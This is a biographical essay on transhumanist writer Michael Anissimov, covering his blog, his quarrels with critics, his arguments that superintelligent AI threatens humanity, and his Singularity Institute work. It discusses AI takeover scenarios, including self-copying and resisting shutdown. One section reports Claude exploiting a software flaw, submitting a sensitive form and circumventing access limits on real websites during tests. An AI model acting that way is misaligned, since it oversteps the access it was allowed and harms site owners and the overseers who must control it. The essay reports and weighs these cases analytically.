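# Michael Anissimov: Transhumanist Blogger and Media Director of the Singularity Institute

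## Early transhumanist work and the Accelerating Future blog

Michael Anissimov is a science and technology writer who ran the transhumanist blog Accelerating Future and worked as media director of the Singularity Institute. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Anissimov entered the transhumanist movement as a student volunteer in the early 2000s and later turned to writing about politics.

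Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits such as ageing and death. In *Transhumanist Values*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) called it a loosely defined movement that had developed over about two decades. Its members were interested in existing technologies, such as genetic engineering, and in expected ones, such as AI and molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules). In 1998, about twenty scientists and writers issued a Transhumanist Declaration. According to The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, they wanted to end ageing, involuntary suffering, the limits of human thinking and humanity's confinement to one planet. They admitted that the new technologies carried serious risks but still endorsed the programme.

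Anissimov belonged to a circle of transhumanists who expected the Singularity, the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence and the changes that would follow, to matter more than any other development. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, the Singularity Institute's bulletin, listed several routes to it: AI, direct links between brains and computers, biological or genetic enhancement of the brain, and whole brain emulation (scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer). Many in the circle thought AI was both the most likely route and the most dangerous. An AI that could improve its own design might do so repeatedly, getting better at it each time (an "intelligence explosion"), and become a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks.

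Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's research fellow, used the term Friendly AI for advanced AI designed to have goals that are good for humans. He and his colleagues saw advanced AI without such goals as an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

The Singularity Institute was founded in 2000 and at first aimed to build advanced AI itself. In 2004 Emerson, who had just become executive director, announced a plan to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. He chose AI over the other routes because it was easier to start on, a small organisation could make more difference to it, and it would probably arrive first. The Institute's policy was not to begin any project with a major potential for existential risk until someone had proved that the result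 would be good for humanity. Its largest donor that spring gave $7,000, and it was looking for $10,000 in matching funds to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary. *Singularity Summit* (2010), a post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, described the mission more defensively, as lowering the risks of creating AI that far exceeds human abilities, though its writer knew the subject only from two blogs and from talking to the Institute's president.

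### Into the movement

The Institute named Anissimov advocacy director in a bulletin on 7 April 2004. Emerson credited him with two years of active work, so he probably began volunteering in 2002, and called him one of the more prominent voices in the singularity community. In his new post, Anissimov would represent the Institute at conferences, reach out to groups and individuals, and write for a wider audience. In the same bulletin, Emerson asked for volunteers for 3 Laws Unsafe, a website timed to the release of the film *I, Robot* that would question whether Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics could make an AI moral. Emerson did not say who was running the website.

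Anissimov's early transhumanist work can first be dated firmly to the World Transhumanist Association's Transvision conference, held at Yale from 27 to 29 June 2003. It was the first Transvision in North America, and the Center for Genetics and Society put attendance at about 130. *Papers at Transvision 2003 USA, June 27-29, Yale*, the list of talks that the association's secretary, James Hughes (2003), circulated in April, describes Anissimov as a computer science student at the City College of San Francisco. Because the movement was small, a student could appear on the programme with leading figures such as Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey. Anissimov's talk was about the consequences of smarter-than-human intelligence. In his abstract, he attributed to "prominent futurists and academics" the forecast that accelerating progress would make such intelligence possible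 by the middle of the century. He promised to review the technologies leading there and suggest what transhumanists could do to make a good outcome more likely.

George Dvorsky, a Canadian transhumanist writer, was on the same list. In Sentient Developments' *Michael Anissimov guest blogging in June* (2009), he recalled first meeting Anissimov in 2003 at a transhumanist conference at Yale. The two had kept in touch, and Dvorsky thought their views of the future were closely aligned. He also described them both as outspoken advocates of animal welfare, vegetarianism and the "abolitionist imperative", the idea that humanity ought to use technology to abolish suffering.

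Dvorsky's post is less reliable on the Immortality Institute, a volunteer organisation that began in 2002 with the stated mission to "conquer the blight of involuntary death". He called Anissimov its founder, but the sources closest to the event name Bruce Klein. The Longevity Meme (2003), a newsletter for people interested in life extension, described Klein as "the founder and driving force" in February of that year. An officer of the Institute, by then called LongeCity, also credited Klein when interviewed by Pellissier (2016), in *We Want to Stop Diseases that Hold Us Back at Every Age*. The programme that Hughes circulated lists Anissimov and another speaker, Kenneth Sills, as co-directors. The Immortality Institute's essay collection, *The Scientific Conquest of Death* (2004), thanks Anissimov, Sills and four others for help with the editing. Anissimov was therefore a co-director in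 2003, and "founder" looks like a mistake or an exaggeration. It is unclear how long he held the title or what he did with it besides editing.

The evidence is thinner still for Anissimov's work at the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes protection against existential risks. Sentient Developments in May 2009 and, a year later, *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise* (Socrates, 2010) both gave his title as Fundraising Director, North America. Socrates is the pen name of a podcast host who interviewed him. The two biographies are not independent sources, since whole sentences match almost word for word, which suggests that Anissimov or one of his organisations supplied a common text. Neither gives a starting date or a sum raised.

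### The blog

Both biographies date Accelerating Future to 2006, but the web address was in use by May 2004, when Emerson sent readers to a page for Anissimov at acceleratingfuture.com. By Dvorsky's account, the blog's main subjects were AI, molecular nanotechnology, transhumanism, intelligence enhancement and extinction risk, and Anissimov took a consistent position across them. The computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in a well-known *Wired* article that some technologies were so dangerous that people should give up developing them. Anissimov largely shared Joy's fears but thought that giving up was infeasible. He wanted researchers to speed up the beneficial technologies, above all intelligence enhancement and Friendly AI, so that greater intelligence would be available to deal with the hazards of the others. His detailed posts on the danger of AI grew out of this view. The strategy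 depends on the helpful technologies arriving first and on people being able to tell in advance which those are.

The readership figures all come from promotional biographies. Sentient Developments reported over five million visits by the end of May 2009, and Socrates over six million by the end of June 2010. An undated speaker biography at World Transformed claims more than 100,000 unique visitors a month and ranks the blog among the most popular on transhumanism. Five million visits in at most forty-one months would be about 120,000 a month. The next million took thirteen months, or about 80,000 a month, but the totals are too rounded to show that the audience shrank. Visits also overstate the number of readers, because one person can visit many times. The figures are roughly consistent, and if they are even roughly right, the blog reached far more people than any transhumanist conference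 did. Dvorsky and Socrates add that posts had reached the front pages of Digg and Reddit, and that the television programme *Attack of the Show* had featured the blog.

According to Sentient Developments, Anissimov also wrote over 1,600 short factual articles for WiseGeek (a website that answered common questions), contributed frequently to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (a transhumanist think tank), and gave talks in several American cities from 2003 onwards. By 2009 he was also the Singularity Institute's media director.

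He also did consulting work within the small transhumanist community. Dvorsky and Socrates name three clients: the Methuselah Foundation, which supports research on ageing; the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology; and Kurzweil Technologies, the company of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. World Transformed reports contracts with more than a dozen transhumanist organisations and companies since 2005, including start-ups that had not yet announced their plans. The sources don't describe what he did for any of them. According to the 2009 text, he had "consulted for" organisations such as the US Navy on behalf of Lifeboat and the Singularity Institute, but according to the 2010 text, he had "briefed the representatives" of such organisations. The 2010 wording is safer to rely on because it claims less, as a briefing may be a single meeting.

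### The quarrel with Futurisms

Accelerating Future was prominent enough to attract a regular opponent. In the autumn of 2009, *The New Atlantis*, a journal about technology and society, started a blog called Futurisms to criticise efforts to remake human beings. *Critiquing the Project to Reengineer Humanity* (2009), published in First Things, recommended the new blog that October. Futurisms' lead writers were Charles Rubin, a political scientist at Duquesne University, and Ari Schulman, a writer and software developer. Their opening post argued that transhumanist ambitions mattered even if most of them failed, because a few successes could disrupt human life and the pursuit itself had harmful effects. *The New Atlantis* eventually had fifteen posts filed under Anissimov's name.

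Anissimov wrote on Accelerating Future that opponents of transhumanism were religious. He quoted an article that said this about three well-known critics, Francis Fukuyama, Leon Kass and Bill McKibben, and added that such people wanted immortality as much as he did but "think they can get it through magic".

Futurisms replied on 29 November 2009 with The New Atlantis' *Looking for Serious Debate*, an angry post with a sound argument. Calling an argument religious or exposing the beliefs of the person who makes it does not refute it. Fukuyama, Kass and McKibben had argued from premises that a reader of any faith or none could assess, and nobody at Futurisms had ever objected to transhumanism on the grounds that suffering leads to paradise. The writer argued that transhumanists were the ones promising paradise on faith, and that people can use such a promise to justify things nobody ought to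 tolerate.

Anissimov replied in the comments, agreeing that his post was no refutation and saying that a proper one would take more time. He said his closing remarks had been about religious bioethicists in general, though he still assumed that the Futurisms writers were religious. He maintained that religion shapes what people find significant, and so shapes their judgements in bioethics even when they never mention it, which the Futurisms writer called evasive. The claim may well be true, but the reason someone holds a view doesn't settle whether the view is right. A further comment, evidently also Anissimov's, asked whether the Futurisms writers wanted to ban all human enhancement or only regulate it carefully, and said he favoured some form of regulation. The writer's reply did not address this question, which was the most useful in the thread.

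Yudkowsky joined in, challenging others to name one paper by a "bioconservative" (an opponent of using technology to alter human nature) that engaged with advanced transhumanist writing, such as his own. The Futurisms writer pointed to several pieces by Rubin, including a 2008 book chapter on Bostrom and others. A commenter at The New Atlantis, apparently Yudkowsky, later conceded that the chapter seemed "reasonably engaged".

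Anissimov went further in a later post, probably in the first months of 2010. He described what he considered a potentially serious problem in transhumanist thinking, and credited Futurisms and an essay by Rubin with prompting him. The New Atlantis welcomed the concession in its response but did not say what the problem was or which essay had raised it. Rubin had by then been making his case for years. According to the philosopher John Messerly's summary, Rubin argued in a 2003 article that love, courage and charity may be inseparable from human finitude, and that there is no reason to expect a post-human world to be better than this one. His 2006 essay *The Rhetoric of Extinction*, according to the summary printed by The New Atlantis, accused transhumanists of finding humanity inadequate and giving up on it.

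Along with the welcome, the Futurisms writer objected to Anissimov's claim that it was "unacceptable" that the body cannot take rifle bullets without severe tissue damage. The writer found this odd, since bullets are meant to hurt people. One reader asked whether the same reasoning would count against curing diseases. This was a fair point, because a bullet's purpose has no bearing on whether a tougher body would be worth having. Another reader, who had just read Rubin's essay, took it as a warning about transhumanism as a monolithic mass movement. He replied that people with different values would form different communities, transhumanist and traditional, which could live side by side and trade.

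Later Futurisms posts criticised Anissimov's defence of "morphological freedom", the claimed right to alter one's own body, and his reply to the novelist Charles Stross about regulating AI research. When malware infected the server that hosted Accelerating Future, Futurisms treated it as an object lesson. Anissimov wrote that he knew nothing about viruses and joked that *The New Atlantis* would take this as proof that the Singularity would never happen. A writer at *The New Atlantis*, almost certainly Schulman, denied having argued anything of the kind. He had studied AI and software verification, and said that anyone who knew the basics would laugh at the idea of guaranteeing that highly complex software will behave in a particular way, let alone a "friendly" one.

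An infected blog is poor evidence about AI design, but the point about guarantees was serious because the Singularity Institute had publicly promised proof of a good outcome before it would start building. The point could also have helped Anissimov's side, since software that nobody can guarantee is a reason to worry about powerful AI. He did not take up that argument. According to the same post, he removed the joke, deleted a reader's comment that had sided with Futurisms, and then deleted his whole post without a note, after Futurisms had saved a copy.

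## His arguments about advanced AI and the replies to them

Anissimov explained why he feared powerful AI in a January 2011 Accelerating Future post called "Yes, The Singularity is the Biggest Threat to Humanity". *Around the Web* (2011), a blogger's list of links, included it on 18 January, and critics replied within days. Near the end of 2012 he wrote separate replies to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who doubted that a superintelligence could transform the world quickly, and the biologist P.Z. Myers, who doubted that anyone could copy a brain into a computer.

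### The biggest threat to humanity

Anissimov's 2011 argument starts with the claim that fairness and decency seem obvious to people but are extremely complex, and would not be obvious at all to other kinds of mind. He argued that an AGI will have them only if somebody does the hard work of building them in.

*Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity* (Munkittrick, 2011), on Discover magazine's website, quotes long passages in which Anissimov expected advanced AIs to copy themselves onto any available computer, improve their own designs and run automated experiments far beyond the capacity of human scientists. He also expected them to invent machines that reproduce, such as robots that make more robots out of carbon from the air. He argued that people are fragile and would die if an AI removed the atmosphere, changed surface temperatures by more than a few dozen degrees, or released artificial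 organisms that outcompeted natural life. An AI with some other goal and no regard for human preferences could do this without hating anyone. Those preferences, he wrote, "are not a magical mist" that makes every kind of mind respect them.

If the premises are true, an AI could be deadly without malice, but it doesn't follow that AI is the biggest threat. To show that, Anissimov would have had to compare it with nuclear war or an engineered plague, and the passages his critics quoted contain no probabilities.

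Greg Fish, a programmer who was apparently answering the same post, disputed two of its supporting points in *waiting for our post-singularity robot overlords* (World of Weird Things, 2011). Anissimov had written that humans eliminated the "lesser" hominids as they rose to dominance. Fish replied that modern humans had interbred with the Neanderthals as well as outcompeting them, which made this a poor model of a higher intelligence wiping out a lower one. Anissimov had also quoted the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and seize resources, without being programmed to, simply because it had a goal. Fish disagreed, arguing that a program that chooses chess moves has no access to the machine's power settings, and no information about them unless a programmer provides it.

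Someone whom Fish addressed as Michael, evidently Anissimov, asked in the comments whether AIs would then never surpass humans in general, even in a million years. He also asked whether a machine that could conquer everyone might exist if he and his friends deliberately built one. Fish refused to answer without knowing how the machine worked. Fish was right that the mere possibility of such a machine is little evidence of danger. But nobody in 2011 could have supplied the design he asked for, and his view of software applies poorly to systems that learn their behaviour from data. He did mention such systems, but assumed that developers could check them after every round of training.

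The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies reprinted Munkittrick's piece, and Richard Loosemore, an AGI researcher with a background in cognitive psychology, made a better objection in the comments. He pointed out that designers choose an AI's motives when they build it. What an AI would do depends on the mechanism that drives it, and Anissimov had not specified one. Anissimov had simply asserted that certain drives would emerge "almost regardless of their initial programming", which Loosemore said was false of a large class of designs, including some of his own. Another commenter answered that the two men agreed on the main point, that a superhuman AI must have the right motives, and differed only on how hard it is to supply them. That seems right, and the difficulty matters because if designers can reliably choose an AI's motives, the remaining danger is that they will be careless.

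A third commenter expected the market to solve the problem, since an AI with no moral sense would be unpleasant to use and its makers would scrap it. The reply was that many people are pleasant to their equals but care nothing for weaker creatures. An AI could likewise understand human morality well enough to please its customers without being motivated by it. Anissimov's argument depends only on the AI lacking that motivation, so an AI that talks sensibly about ethics does not refute it.

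### Whether an AI can act outside computers

Munkittrick, a recent graduate in bioethics, set aside the moral question and asked how an AI would do any of these things. He argued that Skynet, the military AI in the *Terminator* films, was dangerous only because people connected it to nuclear weapons and a robot army at once. On a closed network it would have been stuck. Even an AI that spread to every computer in the world would need people to do everything else, and if it started a nuclear war it would destroy its own power supply. He found it preposterous that an AI could trick the scientists who had helped program it into letting it out.

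In the comments he wrote that an AI would have no electricity of its own and no raw materials, because mining and harvesting still depended on human labour. It would also have few machines to control, because most needed a person. A car, for example, had no autopilot and could not fill its own tank. He conceded that a world full of networked robots would pose a different kind of threat, but thought it was a long way off.

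Several readers pointed out that an AI could do harm without a body. It could earn money online and pay people to do its physical work without fooling them. It could also disrupt the communications used to supply cities with food. The year before, trading algorithms had taken about seven hundred points off the Dow Jones index within minutes. One reader doubted that developers would even try to contain an AGI, because they would want applications and results as soon as possible.

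Munkittrick replied that Anissimov's case depended on a "hard take-off", a sudden jump from the first AGI to overwhelming power. A commenter disagreed, saying that the post made no claim about speed and that a takeover lasting years would be just as bad. The commenter was mostly right, although Anissimov's remark that the first really advanced AGI would already be superintelligent suggests a fast take-off.

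Recent events bear on this dispute. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, acted on real websites during tests and internal work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

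Developers connected AI to the internet themselves to get work out of it, much as the sceptical reader had predicted, rather than keeping it on Munkittrick's closed network. It did not have to trick its way online, and once connected, it could affect other people's computers without hands. The episode also counts a little against Loosemore, since Anthropic did not choose this behaviour when it designed the model.

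The incident is weak evidence for the rest of Anissimov's case. Anthropic judged its real-world impact minimal. It also found that even in more serious cybersecurity incidents earlier in the year, its models kept to the exercises testers had given them and did not hide what they had done. Claude ran on electricity and hardware that people supplied, and the company could withdraw its web access, so Munkittrick's point about dependence still stands. Getting round an obstacle during an assigned task does look more like Omohundro's chess robot than a film villain. But submitting a form is a far smaller feat than removing the atmosphere, and these reports don't show how an AI would get from one to the other.

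### Kelly and "thinkism"

Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a subtler version of Munkittrick's complaint. In The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), he accepted that people could build a machine smarter than themselves, quite possibly before 2045, but denied that much would happen the next day. He was criticizing an essay from the Singularity Institute that imagined a new AI absorbing the internet's spare computing power within hours. The AI would learn to design artificial proteins in a few more hours, then email orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, a courier would deliver proteins that assembled themselves into a device for building more advanced nanotechnology.

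Kelly called the belief behind this "thinkism", the idea that enough intelligence can solve problems without slow experiments. No amount of reading will reveal how cells age, he argued, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a cell's metabolism does not speed up when the scientist thinks faster. In his view, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run quickly, but someone has to test them against real processes, which run no faster. Kelly still hoped that AI would speed up discovery significantly.

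The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) called this one of the most substantive critiques of a fast AI take-off by a prominent intellectual. Anissimov's answer, *Think Twice* (2013), survives in a repost from the end of January. He divided the dispute into two questions: how much data an agent needs to reach a given conclusion, and whether experiments can go faster than people are used to.

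On the first point, he argued from history that people often have all the pieces of a discovery and fail to put them together. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, but the first historic flight was in 1783. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device with about thirty bronze gears that displayed the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets, had no equal for more than 1,400 years. He suggested that a sufficiently clever person might have put the pieces together sooner.

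Some of his dates are doubtful. He wrote that a text from "8th century India" mentioned inoculation against smallpox, dated the knowledge to about 750 BC, and asked why it took another 2,550 years to reach vaccination in 1796. The text is probably the *Mādhava-nidāna*, a Sanskrit medical treatise that scholars usually place around AD 700. If he meant AD 750, the delay was 1,046 years. He also said that it took almost 500 years after lenses became widespread in 1280 for microscopes to reveal cells, but he dated the discovery of cells to 1665, which is only 385 years later.

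The corrected gaps are still long, so the mistakes do not defeat the argument. A bigger weakness is that Anissimov chose his examples with hindsight. He admitted that the Greeks may have lacked a large and stable enough society to keep making complex gears. Better lenses also needed better glass and generations of grinding, the kind of slow practical work Kelly had in mind.

Anissimov cited a portrait of Napoleon, only 6 pixels by 7, that half the respondents in one study identified correctly. At 4 bits for each of its 42 pixels, enough for sixteen shades of grey, the picture takes 168 bits. He inferred that scientific breakthroughs might also need less information than people suppose.

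Recognising Napoleon is an easier kind of task, though. Picking one face out of a thousand familiar ones takes only about 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no answers can separate 1,024 possibilities. The respondents already remembered Napoleon's face, so the picture only had to distinguish it from others they knew. Someone who had never seen him could not have worked out his features from 42 grey squares. A scientist looking for an unknown law is closer to that person, because no list of known candidates is sure to include the right one.

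There is also a limit that no intelligence can get past. By Bayes' rule, data D change the relative odds of two theories, A and B, as follows:

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(D|A) / P(D|B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The left side is the odds after seeing the data, and the last bracket is the odds before. The middle bracket compares how strongly each theory predicted what happened. If both predicted it equally well, that bracket equals 1 and the odds don't change, however long anyone thinks. Only a new observation for which the theories make different predictions, such as a result from Kelly's collider, can change them.

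Einstein was a better example for Anissimov, because special relativity explained results that physicists already had. A discovery can depend on a new idea or on new data, and neither man offered a way to tell which a cure for ageing would need.

On his second question, Anissimov named four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, run it more efficiently, run many in parallel, and choose the most useful ones. He described a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once, using 23 nanolitres of each, and imagined warehouses full of such machines. He suggested that an AI could drop a cell-sized diamond grain in a microscopic vacuum chamber thousands of times, instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. He also pointed to the Second World War, when by his rough guess innovation ran three or four times faster than before. That example is awkward for him because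 the Manhattan Project had to build enormous industrial plants before it had a bomb.

The four methods would help a great deal, but running experiments in parallel doesn't make each one faster. If a problem needs a thousand experiments of one month each, running them one after another takes 83 years. Running them all at once takes a month, provided that none depends on the result of another. If they fall into ten rounds, each designed from the results of the last, they take ten months, and adding more robots won't shorten that. Choosing better experiments can reduce the number of rounds. A trial of whether a treatment adds twenty years to human life is harder to speed up, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

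Faster thinking does not remove the wait for experimental results either. Anissimov compared neurons that fire 200 times a second with chips that run at two billion cycles a second, and imagined minds running ten million times faster than ours. He calculated that such a mind could live through all the time since the dinosaurs in 2,400 years, but the correct figure is about 24 years. Comparing clock speeds also doesn't show how much faster a mind would think, because the brain uses tens of billions of neurons at once. Even if a mind did run ten million times faster, it would still have to wait a day for the result of a one-day experiment. That day would feel to it like more than 27,000 years, which it could use to plan the next experiment very well.

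Anissimov partly admitted this. He wrote that physical experiments would still be needed to check models, but that once a model had passed, an AI could use it at millions of times real speed. Kelly had already granted a significant acceleration, so their remaining disagreement was about its size. Anissimov was inconsistent on this point. Early in the essay he said that nobody had enough information to be confident either way about a superintelligence giving people indefinite lifespans, but by the end he wrote that superintelligences would "quickly dissolve" the difficulties of biology.

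How far an AI could get without waiting for experiments depends on the field. It could get furthest in mathematics, because proofs don't require experiments. In physics, a theorist can work out what a theory predicts, but somebody has to run an experiment to learn whether the prediction is true.

An AI might find a protein design by calculation, but in the Institute's own example it still has to order the proteins from laboratories and wait two days for the courier. The example also assumes that the first batch works. If it failed, Kelly could argue that every new attempt would mean another wait. Anissimov could reply that an AI would need fewer attempts because it would order hundreds of different designs at once.

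### Myers and whole brain emulation

The exchange with Myers was narrower and concerned whole brain emulation. Myers had read a blogger's short description of the method, which was to slice a preserved brain thinly, scan the slices and simulate the result. He replied that it could not work because a scan would have to record the chemical state of every cell, down to the ions in each compartment. He knew of no way to preserve tissue that leaves its chemistry intact.

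In *Comprehensive Copying Not Required for Uploading* (2013), also a repost, Anissimov called this a reasonable attack on one method using present technology. But the 130-page report behind the blog post, by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, listed eleven levels of detail, from a simulation of the brain's large functional modules to one of the quantum behaviour of single molecules. Anissimov placed Myers's target at the fifth level, a simulation of every axon and dendrite (the fibres that carry signals between neurons), although Myers's list of measurements includes finer chemical detail. Myers conceded in his comments that researchers might model each part of the brain by its inputs and outputs, without tracking every molecule.

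That concession helps Anissimov less than he thought. Copying a particular person's brain would take more than a model of how a brain region generally works. It would also need some record of what makes that brain different from others. Anissimov thought it unlikely that a useful emulation would need the chemical state of every cell nucleus, but he gave no evidence. The report left the required level of detail to be settled in a first phase of research, so Myers had no proof that it must be molecular either.

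Anissimov had a stronger argument about speed. Myers had objected that nobody could simply run a simulated brain faster, because neurons depend on precise timing. Anissimov quoted Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Institute, who replied that one could speed up the brain and a virtual environment by the same factor. If a simulation runs a thousand times faster than life, the computer processes a 5-millisecond gap between two signals in 5 microseconds, but the gap is still 5 milliseconds in simulated time. Every other delay shrinks in the same proportion, so the simulated neurons keep the timing they depend on.

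The solution works only while the mind stays in its virtual world. Shulman accepted that the mind could not practicably interact with the outside in real time and would have to exchange text, audio and video files with slower minds. Anissimov added that simulating the surroundings would take little computing power compared with simulating the mind. That may be true of a room or a landscape, but a virtual laboratory accurate enough to reveal new facts about chemistry would take far more, and someone would have to check its results in a real laboratory, at the pace Kelly described.

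## The media director's job and his departure from the Institute

Anissimov had been the Singularity Institute's media director for almost four years when he replied to Kelly and Myers. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which cites the Institute's own list of accomplishments, the Institute hired him in early 2009. He had started by 29 May, when Dvorsky referred to him by that title on Sentient Developments.

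The Institute's leadership was changing. Emerson left early that year, and Michael Vassar, who had written about the risks of molecular manufacturing, introduced himself as president on 16 February. In MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009), Vassar sent readers to an archive of his writings on Anissimov's website, so the two already had some connection. It is unclear what Anissimov did for the Institute between becoming advocacy director in 2004 and taking the new job. The chronology's compiler could not tell whether he had left and come back or only changed positions.

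He may not have worked full time. Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of GiveWell, interviewed members of the Institute's staff that February and asked them to describe everything it was doing. They mentioned research, books, a fellowship programme and "evangelism", but no press work. They listed four full-time employees, with salaries from about $36,000 to $80,000 a year, and Anissimov was not among them. He could have been a part-timer or a contractor, or they could have forgotten him, since the list comes from rough notes of a conversation. The Institute spent about $500,000 a year, so its media director probably did not run a department.

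### Press and public communications

The Institute had long had trouble explaining itself. In 2006, a reader of Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* complained that the Institute's members said they feared the Singularity would go wrong, yet promised on their website to "accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". Emerson replied that the Institute aimed to find out whether Friendly AI was feasible and to build it only if it was. He admitted that the website had given the wrong impression and that some of it was four or five years out of date.

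Most of what is known about Anissimov's dealings with reporters and officials comes from two near-identical biographies from 2009 and 2010. Both say that he spoke informally with reporters at outlets such as *The New York Times*, *New Scientist*, the *Financial Times* and *The Guardian*. The 2009 text also lists the offices of US senators and congressmen, but the version Socrates published a year later lists regional newspapers instead. Neither text gives a date, name or subject for any of these conversations or for the Navy briefing, and the talks with reporters may not have led to articles.

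In a July 2009 news release about that year's Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute (2009) gave Vassar's telephone number for journalists to call. MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) directed them to Anissimov instead. The Institute had just put a press kit online, with a letter from the executive director, an overview of its research, short biographies and a selection of articles.

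His public writing for the Institute included a December 2009 blog post about The Uncertain Future, a website where visitors could build their own mathematical model of how advanced technology would affect civilisation over the next century. He also gave interviews, including one with Socrates in June 2010 about the Institute and the Summit, which opened about six weeks later.

In 2012, he worked on a new website for the Institute. Louie Helm, the director of development, credited "Anissimov and many others" with its look and feel in a July newsletter from MIRI (2012). The staff reorganised the site into six main sections, moved most of the research papers to a new template and checked every reference by hand. They also added a page with the Institute's policies and its tax forms since 2000.

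The same newsletter advertised for a communications director. The Institute evidently wanted someone whose work would overlap with Anissimov's, perhaps at a higher level. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, later thanked Anissimov for taking on public communications unasked when he saw that nobody was doing it. Anissimov may therefore have been doing some of the work the Institute was trying to hire for.

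The speaker biography at World Transformed has the longest list of press coverage. It names nine outlets that covered the Institute during his tenure: *TIME* (in a front-page article), *Forbes*, *The New York Times*, NPR, *Scientific American*, *Popular Science*, *Popular Mechanics*, *GQ* and *Playboy*.

The *Forbes* item is easy to confirm. Forbes (2009) covered that year's Summit in an article dated 12 October. One speaker, evidently the investor Peter Thiel, argued that the economic slump was really a crisis of technology. He said credit is a claim on future growth, so a severe credit crisis means people were wrong about how much growth was coming. Over lunch, two hedge fund managers told the reporter they had flown in from London for the weekend because the Singularity was vital to their long-term investments.

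*Popular Science* also covered the 2009 conference, in an article by Stuart Fox that Timelines dates to 2 October, the day before the conference opened. The Institute says on MIRI's page about the Summit that *TIME* covered the 2010 conference.

All three articles were about the Summit, where reporters could find dozens of well-known speakers, so it is hard to say how much of the coverage Anissimov won himself. In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Muehlhauser credited Vassar with getting the Institute into "many top media outlets". The World Transformed biography describes the coverage only as happening "under Anissimov's tenure", which doesn't establish that he was responsible for it. It also mentions an *IEEE Spectrum* article by John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, that featured Anissimov's own writing.

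### His part in the Singularity Summit

The Summit was the Institute's best-known public activity. It grew from a free one-day event in 2006 into a two-day conference in the San Francisco Bay Area or New York, with about twenty-five speakers and more than 800 attendees. According to the World Transformed biography, Anissimov "co-created the concept" in 2005, when he was 21.

Nobody involved in the first Summit is known to have confirmed this. The press release that Yudkowsky (2006) sent to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* names Emerson, Todd Davies of Stanford University and the publicist Renee Blodgett as the media contacts. Emerson and Thiel were to moderate. The release does not mention Anissimov. Emerson also asked Fight Aging! to correct its description of the conference as mainly the Institute's work. He wrote that Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program had organised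 the event and the Institute had co-sponsored it.

A year later, Emerson (2007) made a larger claim in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, a press release for the second conference. Emerson explained why the public needed to discuss advanced AI, "which is why I have created the summit". Later accounts name other founders. Singularity University (2012), a school for business and technology leaders that Kurzweil co-founded, credited Kurzweil and Thiel, and MIRI's own page also lists the Institute.

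These accounts do not refute Anissimov's claim. He could have helped conceive the conference in 2005 without organising it, and institutions tend to credit the famous founders. But the claim comes from a speaker biography, which speakers usually supply themselves, and "co-created the concept" could describe anything from a detailed plan to a conversation. Without a document from 2005 or an account from someone else who was there, the claim remains unconfirmed.

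He does not seem to have been a leading organiser in the next few years either. Modha, an IBM researcher who spoke at the 2008 Summit, thanked Emerson, Susan Fonseca-Klein, Bruce Klein and Jonas Lamis for organising what was evidently that event.

The evidence is better from 2009 onwards. LessWrong's *Michael Anissimov*, a short wiki entry, states that he co-organised the Summit from 2009 to 2012. This is probably his own claim, because the entry's history shows that an account in his name added 202 characters, exactly the length of the two sentences that give his job and his part in the Summit. There is separate evidence for 2009. Cobb (2009), in *October 21, 2009 Episode*, interviewed Vassar and Anissimov on his podcast "in their capacity as organizers" of the conference they had just held in New York. Cobb's notes call Vassar the person responsible for organising it.

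Muehlhauser's January 2013 newsletter contains tributes to Vassar and to Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, who organised the 2010, 2011 and 2012 conferences. He called them the two people "chiefly responsible" for building the Summit into what it had become. The newsletter does not mention Anissimov. Two months later, in MIRI's *March Newsletter*, Muehlhauser wrote that Anissimov had "worked very hard on the Singularity Summit" and thanked him for helping to build it to the point where somebody wanted to buy it.

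The two newsletters are compatible, because "chiefly" doesn't exclude other people. Anissimov worked on the Summit under Vassar and alongside Willey. "Co-organised" is fair if it means he belonged to the team, but not if it suggests he ran the conference as their equal. Muehlhauser's tribute doesn't describe Anissimov's tasks, but publicity is the most likely, given his title and the interviews.

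### From movement-building to research

Vassar stepped down in late 2011 to start a medical research company, and Muehlhauser took over. Around then, Singularity University approached the Institute about buying the Summit. The negotiations lasted a year, during which the staff prepared the October 2012 conference, the press kit and the new website.

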